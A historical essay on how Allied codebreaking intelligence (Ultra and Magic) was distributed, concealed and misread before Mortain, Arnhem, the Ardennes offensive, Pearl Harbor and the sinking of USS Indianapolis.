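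Commanders were also tempted to use Ultra without cover. The synthesis calls the temptation "well-nigh irresistible at times" for men who had to answer for the result of a battle. Representatives gave daily reminders and higher headquarters sent periodic directives, but these proved "somewhat inadequate". One representative reduced the regulations to five simple rules and put them on a poster in his Ultra room. The synthesis describes no particular breach, but its account is still some evidence of a problem, because the representatives were responsible for preventing breaches and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

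### The warning before Mortain

At the end of July 1944 the Americans broke out of Normandy through Avranches, a town near the coast. Patton's Third Army advanced south through a narrow corridor there. Late on 2 August Hitler decided to cut the corridor with an armoured attack from Mortain, about 20 miles to the east. Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, his commander in the west, objected but began to assemble the tanks.

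Bennett's *ULTRA and the Allied Breakout in Normandy* finds that neither Ultra nor any other source gave a hint of the plan before 5 August. The Allies could read about some of Kluge's movements, but his front was collapsing, and he might have been pulling tanks out of the line to cover a retreat. On the 5th several signals showed that something more serious was coming. One reported the 2nd SS Panzer Division regrouping between Mortain and Sourdeval, a few miles to the north. Clear warnings came only the next evening. The times below come from Bennett, the magazine writers Floyd and Lippman, and the official history of British intelligence as quoted in a blog article, *The Mortain counterattack* (2013).

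| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19.48, 6 August | Codebreakers decode the first message about an attack on Mortain |
| 20.01 | Bletchley signals that the 2nd SS Panzer Division will attack Mortain and then St Hilaire |
| 21.40 | Bletchley signals that a German fighter corps has agreed to support the division |
| 00.11, 7 August | Bletchley signals that parts of five panzer divisions are to attack westwards |
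| Between 00.38 and about 02.00 (accounts differ) | The German attack begins |
| By 04.00 | General Bradley and his senior commanders have a complete picture of the German plan |

If the attack began at the earliest of these times, Bradley's American 12th Army Group had at most four hours and 50 minutes' notice, and it had only 27 minutes after the signal that showed the attack's full size. It had any warning only because the Germans were late. According to an American air force history, also quoted in *The Mortain counterattack*, they had meant to start at 18.30, more than an hour before the codebreakers decoded the first message.

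Bradley later wrote that Ultra had been "of little or no value" at Mortain because a few hours' notice was too short for any major defensive preparations. He had received about the same notice a month earlier, when the Panzer Lehr Division attacked near St Lô, and Bennett thinks he had time to prepare then. But in July he had already known for more than a day that the division was moving to his front, so he needed the last signal only to learn when it would attack. At Mortain his staff had to work out almost everything in one evening.

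Patton needed less time because his precaution was simpler. He thought the Germans were bluffing, but that night he ordered three divisions near St Hilaire to halt in case First Army needed them. If he had been right about the bluff, the halt would have delayed the divisions by only a few hours.

### What the 30th Division knew

The attack fell mainly on the US 30th Division, which had taken over Mortain barely six hours before the Germans cut off one of its battalions. According to Floyd, the men were exhausted and had hoped for a rest. They arrived by truck without maps of the area and moved into trenches that the 1st Division had left. About 700 of them held Hill 314, also known as Hill 317, a rocky hill east of the town.

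Bletchley sent the signals no lower than General Courtney Hodges at First Army. Hodges could have ordered the 30th Division to be on its guard, but he could not have told it exactly when or where the Germans would attack. Bennett, who knew the signals well, wrote that he would like to know how far they had influenced Hodges. Neither Bennett nor Floyd mentions any warning to the division before the attack.

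If Hodges had passed on the 20.01 signal in full, the division could have alerted its roadblocks and artillery and told the men on the hill what to expect, but it could hardly have dug better positions or brought up many more troops before midnight. So the rule against telling the division probably did less harm than the late arrival of the decrypts. The men also had some warning from the German shelling, which had begun that evening.

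The Germans took Mortain in the first hours, but by one o'clock that afternoon their attack was bogging down. The battalion on the hill held out for five days with support from five artillery battalions, and fighter-bombers attacked the German columns in daylight. Bennett says Ultra certainly helped provide targets for the air raids. The division suffered about 1,800 casualties.

### The legend of an early warning

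*The Ultra Secret*, by Winterbotham, gives a more dramatic version, in which the codebreakers read Hitler's order to Kluge days before the attack, giving Bradley time to prepare. Others have repeated it. An account on a BBC page says that Ultra reported the order on 3 August and that this doomed the attack. The historian Richard Overy wrote that Ultra revealed the time of the attack and that Bradley placed forces in "strongly fortified areas" to meet it. That description is hard to reconcile with tired men arriving by truck and moving into another division's trenches.

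Floyd gives a weaker version of the story, in which the codebreakers read Hitler's argument with Kluge but could not tell when or where the attack would come, or whether Hitler would cancel it. Bennett contradicts even this, explaining that the Allies never heard such arguments because the German generals kept them to staff meetings and secret telephone calls. His account is more reliable because he worked from the signals themselves. But he claims in his introduction that the Allies knew Hitler's plans for a counterattack almost as soon as the German commanders did, although by his own chronology nearly four days passed between Hitler's decision and the first clear signal.

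Ultra was more useful to Bradley once the attack had begun. On the morning of 8 August he decided to try to surround the German armies while their tanks were still pushing west. That evening he received a decrypt of an order, sent a day earlier, to renew the attack towards Avranches. The decrypt assured him that the Germans were still moving deeper into the trap, though it came too late to prompt his decision.

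On 15 August 1944 Bradley wrote that many of the German divisions had probably escaped, and he sent more than half of the corps at Argentan, on the southern edge of the Falaise gap, to the east. The Allies then intercepted Kluge's order to withdraw, which showed that the Germans had not yet left. Bradley later conceded that intelligence had misled him, and that he might otherwise have sent another corps north to help close the gap.

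## Arnhem and the Ardennes, 1944

Field Marshal Montgomery and General Bradley received Ultra every day and knew what it was. In September 1944 Montgomery sent an airborne division to Arnhem, in the Netherlands, after decrypts had placed two German armoured divisions in the area. In December the Germans surprised Bradley's troops in the Ardennes, the wooded hills of Belgium and Luxembourg. Hinsley thinks the Allies might have avoided both setbacks by considering Ultra more carefully. London had tried to disguise the source from Freyberg on Crete, but no one had disguised it from Montgomery or Bradley, so their mistakes must have had other causes.

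### The plan and the warnings

Montgomery wanted to cross the lower Rhine and swing round the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. Under his first plan, Comet, the British 1st Airborne Division would seize bridges over three Dutch rivers for General Miles Dempsey's Second Army. On 10 September Market Garden replaced Comet. Two American airborne divisions would now land further south, so the British division could concentrate on Arnhem, the most distant objective. The ground troops had to reach Arnhem along one narrow road.

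The armoured divisions were the 9th and 10th SS Panzer, which formed II SS Panzer Corps and had barely escaped from Normandy. The dates below come mainly from Klinkert's *Operation Market Garden* (2019) and Ritchie's *Arnhem* (2024), an RAF study of the air photographs and other intelligence.

| Date in September | Report | Known recipients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Decrypt: parts of both divisions are to rest and refit in the area of Venlo, Arnhem and 's-Hertogenbosch | Montgomery's headquarters and other Ultra recipients |
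| 6 | Decrypt: the corps headquarters and the 9th SS are to be at Arnhem | The same |
| 8 | Dutch resistance: SS and army troops have moved into barracks and schools around Arnhem | Allied intelligence |
| 11 to 13 | Dutch resistance: parts of the 9th SS have arrived, and "panzer troops" are in a named barracks | Montgomery's and Eisenhower's headquarters |
| 14 | Dutch resistance: the 9th SS is at particular places north-east of the town | MI6 |
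| 15 | Decrypt: a German army group has its headquarters at Oosterbeek, beside Arnhem | Montgomery's and Eisenhower's headquarters |
| 16 | Weekly summary from Eisenhower's headquarters: two weakened SS armoured divisions are near Arnhem | Too late for the planners |

The first decrypt was vaguer than many accounts of the battle suggest. In the text printed by HistoryNet, the "battleworthy elements" of four panzer divisions were to stay in action while "elements not operating" went to the rear. The three towns are 30 to 45 miles apart, so the order did not place anyone at the bridge. The decrypt of the 6th narrowed the area to Arnhem but did not show how many men or tanks would arrive.

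### What Montgomery's headquarters made of them

Montgomery's staff accepted that the order was genuine. The first written response has not survived, but Ritchie infers from later papers that it was sceptical. The divisions might not have carried out the order in such a chaotic retreat, and the staff knew that both had lost most of their strength.

Dempsey was more worried. He wrote in his diary that the Germans would probably do all they could to hold Arnhem and Nijmegen, and he proposed crossing the Rhine at Wesel instead. Montgomery insisted on Arnhem. The British chiefs of staff supported him because an advance there might cut off the sites from which the Germans had begun firing V-2 rockets at London on 8 September. But because of the decrypts, Montgomery and Dempsey agreed to use three airborne divisions instead of one.

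After that, the staffs in Belgium became more confident even as reports of the SS divisions accumulated. On 12 September Lieutenant-Colonel Anthony Tasker, intelligence chief of First Allied Airborne Army, visited them from England. They told him that many of the German units once suspected of being near Arnhem had gone to the front. He left believing there was no direct evidence of much there beyond anti-aircraft guns.

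General Strong, Eisenhower's intelligence chief, took the Dutch reports seriously enough to alarm General Walter Bedell Smith, Eisenhower's chief of staff. Bedell Smith went to Montgomery and proposed landing a second division at Arnhem, if necessary at the expense of the American landings further south. Bedell Smith recalled that Montgomery "waved my objections airily aside".

Klinkert explains that the Germans had caught many agents whom the British had parachuted into the Netherlands. The British therefore distrusted the Dutch resistance, fearing that the Germans had penetrated it too. But the Dutch reports agreed with decrypts that the Dutch had never seen. Only Ultra recipients could make this comparison, and it should have raised their confidence in both sources. Ritchie finds that Montgomery's intelligence staff rated the Dutch information as possible but by no means certain, and continued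 to insist that the corps was too weak to matter.

Accounts differ about Brigadier Williams, who ran that staff. Klinkert lists him among the officers who tried to warn Montgomery. Ritchie quotes a review that Williams's headquarters issued on 18 September, after the fighting had begun, in which it still maintained that the 9th SS "cannot be in a very formidable state". Williams may have voiced doubts in private, but the surviving papers show him reassuring others.

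### What the 1st Airborne Division was told

The division received the warning about II SS Panzer Corps without its true source. Higher headquarters attributed the information to prisoners and other ordinary sources. On 7 September the division's planners wrote that "one of the broken Panzer divisions" had gone north of Arnhem to refit, with perhaps 50 tanks. They expected German troops of all kinds in the area to amount to roughly one division. By the next day they had added the second panzer division to their assessment.

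General Frederick Browning, who commanded the British Airborne Corps, also mentioned the panzer corps when he briefed senior officers for Comet. Those officers included Brigadier Gerald Lathbury, whose brigade was later sent to capture the Arnhem bridge. In 1954 Lathbury told an official historian that no later briefing had repeated the warning. "I certainly never considered it in my plan," he wrote.

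A brigade summary of 13 September still warned of some 10,000 troops to the north, who might be "a battle-scarred Pz Div or two reforming". The next day, after Tasker's visit to Belgium, the division issued what it called "a more optimistic estimate". It argued that the Germans were so short of men that every able-bodied soldier must be at the front, so the barracks at Arnhem were unlikely to hold fighting troops.

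That was a deduction about where German soldiers ought to be, whereas the Dutch had reported the locations of some of them. The division's officers were poorly placed to object because they could not compare the Dutch reports with the decrypts, and in England they relied on the headquarters in Belgium for most of their information. Even First Allied Airborne Army's access to Ultra is disputed. Ritchie finds that it received Ultra but lacked the wider intelligence needed to interpret it, while a Ministry of Defence booklet, *Operation Market Garden*, states that it did not receive Ultra.

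### Brian Urquhart and the photographs

Major Brian Urquhart, Browning's intelligence officer, argued that German armour near Arnhem made the plan too dangerous. He showed Browning photographs of tanks parked under trees. Browning questioned whether the tanks were serviceable, and soon afterwards the army sent Urquhart away, officially because of his health. Cornelius Ryan's *A Bridge Too Far* and the film based on it made this the battle's most famous ignored warning.

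In 1967 Urquhart told Ryan that he had received some low-level photographs, but in his memoirs he claimed to have ordered the flight himself to convince Browning. Ritchie finds no record of a low-level flight to look for tanks, and thinks the committee that approved such dangerous missions would have refused one.

In 2014 researchers found photographs from a high-altitude flight on 12 September 1944 in a Dutch university's collection. They show Panzer IIIs and early Panzer IVs with short guns in a forest a few miles north of Arnhem. The tanks had gone by that afternoon. Neither SS division is known to have used such old tanks in the battle. Ritchie thinks they probably belonged to a training regiment of the Hermann Göring Division, whose commander had orders to send his remaining men south. On 17 September American paratroopers met the same mixture of old tanks near Son, about 40 miles from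 the forest.

Urquhart was right about the danger, but his best-known evidence probably concerned other troops. Browning's question about the tanks was reasonable, and an experienced interpreter could have judged that they belonged to a training unit. The decrypts and the Dutch reports were much better evidence for Urquhart's case. According to Klinkert, officers at Urquhart's level did not receive Ultra, though Urquhart had noticed a mention of the panzer corps in a report from Montgomery's headquarters.

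### Ignored or ambiguous?

The airborne troops landed on 17 September. The ground troops did not reach Arnhem, and the Germans effectively destroyed the 1st Airborne Division.

HistoryNet argues that the decrypts and Dutch reports should have shown the Allies that the operation had little chance of success. But Montgomery's staff were right that the SS divisions had few tanks. Hardly any German tanks were near Arnhem on the first day, and the armour that later fought there in strength came from elsewhere. The British airborne division had also brought anti-tank guns.

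They were wrong to conclude that the divisions could do little. The SS troops still had armoured cars, half-tracks, plenty of ammunition and experienced officers, and they had trained to fight airborne landings before the Normandy invasion. They also formed the core of a much larger force that the Germans improvised from trainees, convalescents, sailors and men retreating from France. Montgomery admitted in his memoirs that he had known about the corps but had badly underestimated how well it could still fight.

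Ritchie thinks the speed with which the Germans assembled this force probably contributed more to their victory than anything else. No decrypt forecast it. Even a commander who fully believed the intelligence about the two divisions could have underestimated the defence. He would have estimated it more accurately by also considering the barracks around Arnhem and the German 15th Army, which was ferrying about 100,000 men across the Scheldt estuary into the Netherlands. Allied aircraft had photographed the ferries, and Ultra had also revealed the crossing.

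The ambiguity about the divisions' strength is a fair defence of the decision to go ahead on 10 September, when Montgomery had just tripled the airborne force. It is a weaker defence of the more optimistic estimates that followed. The Dutch reports of 11 to 14 September answered one of the staff's original doubts, whether the divisions had obeyed the order to move, and should have made the staff more cautious. Klinkert concludes that the Allies had the right information and that the fault lay with British commanders determined to strike the decisive blow against Germany.

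### The signs of the Ardennes offensive

On 16 December the Germans attacked the US V and VIII Corps in the Ardennes, where VIII Corps held a front of 70 to 90 miles. EUCMH's *American vs. British Intelligence* (2025) explains that Eisenhower had ordered only minimal forces to hold the Ardennes while he built up strength for offensives to the north and south. The Americans suffered about 70,000 casualties in the battle.

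On 28 December 1944, less than two weeks after the Germans attacked in the Ardennes, the head of SIS sent the director of military intelligence a paper on signs of the offensive in the decrypts. The National Archives holds it as *Report on indications of German December 1944 counter-offensive in Ardennes*. Winterbotham nevertheless later claimed that no one, at Bletchley or anywhere else, had found evidence of the offensive. Forrest Pogue, the US Army's official historian of Eisenhower's command, also told an NSA audience in 1980 that "nothing was coming from Ultra", in a talk published as *The Ardennes Campaign*.

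Decrypts had also kept arriving. Van Doren (2005), in *A Historic Failure in the Social Domain*, cites Bennett's count of more than 11,000 Ultra signals to field commands between October 1944 and January 1945. About half, or roughly 45 a day, concerned the western front, though the total includes the weeks of the battle.

Ultra and other sources gave the Allies several pieces of the picture:

- Trains were carrying more troops and supplies west. Peter Calvocoressi of Hut 3 later recalled that the increase in railway traffic had made the section suspicious.
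- The Germans were moving scarce fuel and ammunition into the region behind the Ardennes, according to HistoryNet.
- They had formed a new panzer army, pulled motorised units out of the line and concentrated much of their air force in the west, as Military History Visualized's *Why were the Allies surprised?* notes from the German official history.
- German commands were asking for air reconnaissance of the crossings over the Meuse, a river well behind the American front.
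- On 26 October a decrypt revealed that the Germans were raising a special force, according to an extract from Beevor's history of the battle reproduced by Shaplin (2019).

None of these was an order to attack, and a defender expecting a large offensive also brings up trains, fuel and fighter aircraft. HistoryNet argues that the location should have shown that the preparations were for an attack, since the Germans had no reason to expect a major Allied attack in the Ardennes. The photographs of the Meuse would also have been much more useful to an attacker.

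The Germans had anticipated this kind of reasoning. According to EUCMH's *German Deception Plan* (2025), they moved the Sixth Panzer Army into open country north-west of Cologne and deliberately let the Allies notice it, so that it looked like a reserve against the American offensive towards the Rhine. Most of the staff officers who moved units and supplies did not know why they were doing so, and no one who knew the plan was allowed to fly, in case the Allies captured him.

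### What the silence concealed

German commanders near their own border could use land-lines instead of radio, and they also imposed wireless silence. The best technical account is *The Sixta History*, which the Bletchley traffic analysts wrote in 1945. A former historian of GCHQ, Bletchley's successor, quotes it in Sigint Historian's *Records and Memory* (2025). The Germans ordered one silence on 13 October to cover the transfer of the Fifth Panzer Army, and another on 9 November. Army Group B, which would carry out the offensive, closed its main operational and supply networks at about the same time.

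In the second half of November the army group resumed using several radio links. A new network for the Sixth Panzer Army appeared on the 28th. After the battle the analysts concluded that the Germans had probably been testing communications for the offensive.

With so few messages to work on, Bletchley broke Bantam, the main Enigma key in the west, only three times in November. The analysts wrote in 1945 that the staffs advising commanders should have known about such gaps. An officer at Bradley's headquarters, who received dozens of signals each day, could not tell how much he was missing unless someone at Bletchley told him.

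Neil Webster, who helped to write the history, recalled some 40 years later that he and a colleague had read a message setting up a radio network for all the armoured divisions, including some from the Russian front. The divisions were to keep silent apart from brief calls to stay in touch. Webster thought this looked like preparation for a counter-offensive and wanted to tell Hut 3. His fellow officers decided against it, partly because "we would look silly if we were wrong".

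Calvocoressi later told him that Hut 3 had its own suspicions but kept to its rule of leaving broad conclusions to the commands. Eisenhower's headquarters did not reach this conclusion itself, so the rule may have kept a good guess from his staff.

Webster wrote from memory, without access to the records. The 1945 history partly contradicts him because it reports no indication of the offensive in decrypted German army messages. Sigint Historian also doubts that the commands would have welcomed an interpretation from Bletchley. But Webster and the history agree that the traffic analysts noticed something unusual, and the history records that two earlier silences had accompanied the movement of German formations.

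### Why no order seemed to mean no attack

Staffs had grown used to finding German plans in Ultra. They had read Rommel's plan before Alam Halfa and, at short notice, the orders for Mortain. After the war, Pogue interviewed the intelligence chiefs and had an assistant read their reports from September onwards. He was astonished by how much prisoners, patrols, spies and aircraft had revealed. He thought the staffs had explained this evidence away on the theory that "if an attack was imminent Ultra would have told us".

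| What the Allies learned | How staffs explained it | What the Germans were doing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New divisions were entering the Ardennes | They were replacing others on a quiet front | Some of the old divisions stayed |
| Commanders had strict orders to save petrol | They were running out | They were saving it for the attack |
| A new panzer army had formed | It would meet the next Allied offensive | It would attack |

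The absence of a warning is good evidence of safety only if a warning would probably have come. Suppose a staff thinks there is a one in five chance of a large attack, and expects Ultra to reveal one nine times out of ten. If Ultra reveals nothing, the chance falls to 0.2 × 0.1 divided by (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or about 2 per cent. But if land-lines and radio silence mean that Ultra would reveal an attack only one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 18 per cent, so the staff should hardly change its estimate.

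Staffs also doubted that the Germans had the strength to attack. The Joint Intelligence Committee in London considered the shortage of oil Germany's greatest weakness, and Eisenhower's headquarters expected Allied aircraft to destroy any columns that came into the open. Wavell had made a similar calculation about Rommel's supplies in 1941. The staffs in 1944 soundly judged what a careful general would risk, but Hitler had chosen this offensive over the objections of Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, his commander in the west.

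Bradley later blamed his intelligence officers for relying "far too heavily on Ultra". Van Doren rejects this explanation, pointing out that decrypts made sense only in combination with other evidence and that Bradley's headquarters at 12th Army Group had a thorough routine for combining them. But the routine does not show how much weight the staff gave each source. The officer there who tracked German units had access to Ultra and used it to stop reports that contradicted it from circulating. This was sensible when a decrypt placed a division in a particular town, but it could easily lead a staff to undervalue other sources when there was no decrypt.

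### The officers who judged otherwise

Colonel Oscar Koch, the intelligence chief of Patton's Third Army, was not deceived by the German build-up, according to RealClearHistory's *Bulge Was an Abysmal Allied Intel Failure* (2017), which calls him the lone exception. He organised his work differently from Bradley's staff. Van Doren describes how Koch kept Ultra from the officer who tracked German units, who had to work out their positions from all the other sources. Koch then compared the result with the decrypts. Because the officer's estimate did not depend on Ultra, Koch would still have had it if the decrypts stopped. One success does not prove that the method caused it, but the method was well suited to conditions that autumn.

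Colonel Dickson, who had come closer than his superiors to predicting the German attack in Tunisia before Kasserine, was now at First Army. He issued a summary on 10 December. His Ultra representative, Adolph Rosengarten, later explained it as a warning that the Sixth Panzer Army was uncommitted and free to attack. Pogue is less impressed, finding that Dickson repeatedly pointed to an area much further north, near the junction with the British. According to the extract that Shaplin reproduces, Dickson settled on the Ardennes on 14 December, but General Edwin Sibert, Bradley's intelligence chief, rejected the idea. Dickson then went to Paris and was there when the attack began, so his own commander doubted that he had taken the danger very seriously.

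Sibert and Dickson were rivals, and each later claimed to have been right. Strong also said he had warned Bedell Smith. These claims are hard to judge because an officer whose estimate listed several possible German moves could later quote the one that happened.

Montgomery's intelligence chief, whom Pogue does not name but whose career matches Williams's, came close to predicting the Ardennes offensive. He wrote that if Hitler were running the war, the Allies could expect a surprise before Christmas. But he thought the cautious Rundstedt was in charge, and he began his next report with the words "How wrong I was".

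### Two different failures

The Allies had an accurate warning before Arnhem, but Montgomery wanted to keep his plan. When Bedell Smith gave him a chance to reconsider, Montgomery treated the matter as settled. More decrypts would probably not have changed his mind, because he already accepted that the panzer corps was there. He needed to decide beforehand what evidence about its strength would make him choose another objective or land more troops at Arnhem.

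Before the Ardennes offensive, Allied staffs most needed to know the gaps in Ultra's coverage. A short statement that Bletchley had broken the main western key only three times in November, and that the Germans had ordered radio silence, would have warned them not to feel safe. It would not have compromised secrecy, since the men who needed it already received Ultra.

Dependence on Ultra does not fully explain why the Ardennes attack surprised the Allies. The decrypts about trains, fuel and the Meuse crossings should have worried any officer who simply believed Ultra. Officers gave these signs less weight than the absence of an attack order in the decrypts. First Army was also preparing its own offensive for 19 December, and the belief that the Germans could only defend themselves suited that plan.

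## American warnings in the Pacific

In December 1944 Bradley's staff received Ultra but did not know how little German traffic Bletchley could read. In the Pacific, three American officers made decisions without decrypts that their superiors had: Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short at Pearl Harbor in 1941, and Captain Charles McVay of the cruiser USS *Indianapolis* in 1945. All three were officially blamed afterward. American submarine captains did receive intelligence from codebreaking, under a label that hid its source.

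### Magic in 1941

Magic was the American name for decrypts of Japanese diplomatic messages. The army and navy produced them jointly, and according to a study in the files of the CIA (1946), they were the greatest source of intelligence on Japanese plans before Pearl Harbor. To keep the Japanese from learning that their messages were being read, the two services followed a policy of "extremely limited distribution". The readers in 1941 were President Roosevelt, the secretaries of State, War and the Navy, General Marshall, Admiral Harold Stark, who headed the navy, and a few senior staff officers.

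Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, and Short, who commanded the army in Hawaii, did not regularly read the deciphered messages. Neither had a machine for deciphering them, although Washington had supplied machines to the British and to General MacArthur's command in the Philippines. The declassified study *Was MAGIC Withheld from Kimmel and Short and, If So, Why?* treats this difference as a serious question.

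No Magic message named Pearl Harbor as a target. The Japanese navy had not told the diplomats about its plan, and the Americans could read very little of the navy's main code. But the diplomatic messages contained several clues, which a joint committee of the U.S. Congress examined in *Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack* (1946).

| What Washington had | What reached Hawaii before the attack |
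| --- | --- |
| Tokyo's instructions to its agents to report exactly where ships lay in Pearl Harbor | Nothing |
| Tokyo's deadlines for reaching an agreement with the United States | Nothing about the deadlines |
| Messages after 28 November showing that Japan was continuing the talks only as a pretence | Nothing |
| Orders to Japanese diplomats to destroy codes | A navy message to Kimmel; Short's staff also learned that the consulate in Honolulu was burning papers |
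| An instruction to deliver Japan's final reply at one o'clock on 7 December, which was 7.30 a.m. in Hawaii | Nothing in time; Marshall's warning arrived after the attack |

### Short prepares for sabotage

On 27 November Stark told Kimmel to consider his dispatch "a war warning". He expected Japan to attack within days, and named the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay peninsula and Borneo as possible targets. He ordered "an appropriate defensive deployment" but did not mention Hawaii. Kimmel did not begin long-range air patrols.

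The same day, the War Department warned Short that the talks seemed to be over and that Japan might attack at any moment. It told him to carry out reconnaissance, take any other measures he thought necessary, and report what he had done, but not to alarm civilians or reveal American intentions. If war was unavoidable, Washington wanted Japan to strike first. The congressional committee discussed the complaint that this was a "do-don't" message, which both ordered and discouraged action.

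Short chose the lowest of his three levels of alert, which covered only sabotage. Time's *Pearl Harbor Report* explains that 37 per cent of Hawaii's population was of Japanese origin, and that he feared sabotage more than an attack from the sea. He thought manoeuvres might stir people up by showing anxiety, although the Honolulu newspapers were already warning of a Japanese strike. His aircraft were parked wing to wing, which made them easier to guard but also easier to bomb. Further messages from Washington about sabotage seemed to support his choice.

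He had earlier information that should have made him doubt it. In January 1941 the secretary of the navy listed the dangers to the base in order of probability, with air attack first and sabotage third. Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened* says the secretary thought the defences were satisfactory against sabotage but not against aircraft, and that Kimmel and Short both received copies of the list. The Army Pearl Harbor Board, whose report the online text *Critical Period* reproduces, found that the best military and naval minds in Hawaii also expected any all-out attack to come by air.

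Short replied to the War Department in a single line that he had alerted his command against sabotage and was in touch with the navy. He did not mention reconnaissance or air defence. General Leonard Gerow, the army's chief war planner, later testified that he had taken this for an answer to a separate message about sabotage. No one wrote back to ask about either omission, and for nine days Short took the silence as approval. Time reported that the Army Board criticised both Marshall and Gerow for not telling Short that his alert was inadequate.

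The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) describes a misunderstanding on both sides. The commanders in Hawaii expected Washington to warn them in time if Hawaii became a target. Washington assumed that the messages of 27 November had made them more vigilant, and did not look closely at what they were doing. Gerow could have corrected Short without mentioning Magic by ordering him to prepare for an air attack. The committee drew the lesson that "supervisory officials cannot safely take anything for granted in the alerting of subordinates".

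### Would Magic have changed their preparations?

The Dorn Report partly supports Kimmel and Short. It concludes that the withheld decrypts might have given them a greater sense of urgency and led them to suspect that Hawaii was a likely target. The instructions about ships are the best evidence for this, because an admiral who read that Tokyo wanted to know the exact berths of his battleships would have had a strong reason to ask why. He might also have learned when to worry from the deadlines and the one o'clock message.

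But the men in Washington had read all of these messages and still expected Japan to strike in South-East Asia. Japanese consuls also reported on ships in other ports, so an order to spy on Pearl Harbor did not by itself mean an attack there. The Judge Advocate General, the Navy's chief lawyer, took a similar view in the U.S. Navy's *Record of Proceedings of Pearl Harbor Court of Inquiry* (1944), calling any causal connection between the disaster and Stark's failure to pass information to Kimmel "entirely speculative".

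Officers in Hawaii also failed to use warnings they did receive. At about 6.30 on the morning of the attack, the navy sank a Japanese submarine just outside the harbour, but no one told Short. Army radar operators later detected the approaching aircraft, and an officer told them not to worry. Men who expect an attack treat a submarine or a radar echo differently, and Kimmel and Short thought Magic would have given them that expectation, though their critics can argue from these failures that more intelligence would also have been wasted.

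Access to Magic would therefore more likely have changed Short's state of alert than the outcome of the battle. He might have dispersed his aircraft and had fighters and loaded guns ready. But he would still have faced the more than 300 Japanese aircraft that killed or wounded 3,435 Americans and destroyed or damaged 188 aircraft and eight battleships.

The first official judgment of the two men did not address this question. In January 1942 a commission under Justice Owen Roberts publicly accused them of dereliction of duty, in a report that could not mention Magic. According to the NSA, the Truman administration released all the relevant documents, including the Magic translations, only for the congressional hearings that began in November 1945. The congressional committee called the failures in Hawaii errors of judgment rather than derelictions of duty, and also criticised the War Department.

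### Convoy positions for submarines

Early in the war, American submarine captains had to search an enormous ocean for ships they rarely found. On an early patrol in 1942, the crew of USS *Gudgeon* expected plenty of merchant ships and met just one target. From 1943, codebreakers could regularly read the messages in which Japanese convoys reported their routes and expected noon positions. The submarine command then radioed the details to any boat that could reach the convoy in time.

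According to Oleson's *Strangling Empire* (2024), these messages began with the word "ULTRA". Only the submarine's communications officer could decipher them, and only the captain and his second-in-command could read them. The captain learned where and when to expect a convoy, and perhaps its speed, but not the source of the information.

He could test this information better than almost anyone else who had not been told its source, because he could see whether the convoy appeared. Unlike readers of the Boniface reports, he also had a label to help him. Even if he did not know what ULTRA meant, he could compare the messages that carried it with ordinary tips and learn which were more reliable.

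A captain could find an empty sea even when the decrypt was accurate, because the convoy might have sailed late or either navigator might have misjudged his position. If the captain could watch 10 miles on each side of the expected track, and the combined errors had a standard deviation of 10 miles, he would miss about one convoy in three. With errors twice as large, he would miss about six in ten. Few records show how many such failures a captain would accept before he began to doubt the messages, so their effect on trust must mostly be inferred.

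A veteran of the codebreaking effort, quoted in Station HYPO's *Silent Victory Beneath the Waves* (2026), recalled that all the submarines on patrol in the central Pacific were sometimes attacking at once on information from radio intelligence. Occasionally only hours passed between the decryption of a message and the report of a sinking. Radio intelligence could also put a slow submarine in front of a fast warship. In an NSA case study from December 1943, USS *Skate* waited near the expected track of the battleship *Yamato*, which could easily outrun a submarine, and damaged her with a torpedo.

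After the war, Vice Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had commanded the Pacific submarines, wrote a statement on the value of this intelligence. He called it "a very modest outline" in his covering letter because people had forgotten so many incidents (Lockwood, 1947, *Communication Intelligence against the Japanese in World War II*). He was also urging the navy not to cut back codebreaking in peacetime, so he had a reason to stress its successes.

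The submarforce's total results are clearer than codebreaking's share of them. The force claimed to have sunk about 4,000 ships during the war, but a postwar committee checked the claims against Japanese records and reduced the figure to about 1,300. Submarines still accounted for more than half of Japan's merchant losses. These totals include chance encounters, and they grew partly because the Americans had more boats and repaired their faulty torpedoes. The navy's wartime record of communications intelligence in submarine warfare would be a better basis for separating the causes. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Cryptologic Documents in the Navy Department Library* lists more than 1,200 pages of it for the first half of 1943 alone.

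### Four submarines in the Philippine Sea

On 14 July 1945, Pacific Fleet headquarters reported from decrypts that four Japanese submarines were leaving Japan to attack American shipping. The dispatches, reprinted in the U.S. Navy's *ULTRA Extracts Regarding Japanese Submarine Movements, I-58 Attack, and Lessons Learned* (1988), gave a rough patrol area for each. I-58 was to go to a point about 500 miles north of a place the codebreakers thought was Palau, though its name had come through garbled.

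Captain McVay's *Indianapolis* delivered parts of the first atomic bombs to the island of Tinian on 26 July. She then stopped at Guam on her way to Leyte in the Philippines, a route that passed between Palau and I-58's assigned station. The table follows *Statement of Dr. William S. Dudley* (1999), in which the navy's director of history traced how the warning about the submarines failed to reach the ship.

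| Officer or headquarters | What he or they knew | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pacific Fleet headquarters, Pearl Harbor | Four submarines were operating in the Philippine Sea | Told Commodore James Carter at Guam |
| Carter | The same | Told Captain Oliver Naquin orally |
| Naquin, operations officer for surface ships in the Marianas | The same | Did not tell the intelligence office at Guam |
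| Intelligence office, Guam | Nothing about the four submarines | Prepared McVay's brief without them |
| McVay | Three reported sightings, one of them old and two doubtful | Sailed on 28 July |

McVay had visited Carter on 27 July and asked about intelligence, explaining that he had been away from the front since Okinawa. Carter did not mention Japanese activity. He later recalled that the port director normally provided such information when a ship received her route. The port director's staff could offer only the three sightings, which McVay had already picked up by radio.

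The staff also telephoned Naquin's office about an escort. Naquin was out, and his assistant said ships that far south did not need one. McVay had often sailed alone and did not insist on an escort. His written orders were to "zigzag at discretion of the commanding officer".

Secrecy explains only part of the failure. On 24 July one of the four submarines had sunk the destroyer escort USS *Underhill* between Okinawa and Leyte. Other American ships were there, so the navy did not need codebreaking to know about the sinking. But the intelligence office at Guam had not heard of it either, and McVay sailed without knowing that a submarine had just sunk an American warship in the same sea.

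### The loss of the *Indianapolis*

The crew did receive one warning on the way. On 28 July a merchant ship's crew reported a periscope about 170 miles ahead of *Indianapolis* and 60 miles off her track. Her crew picked up a message about the search that followed, and her officers worked out that the submarine could not catch the cruiser at her present speed. The searchers found nothing they could confirm.

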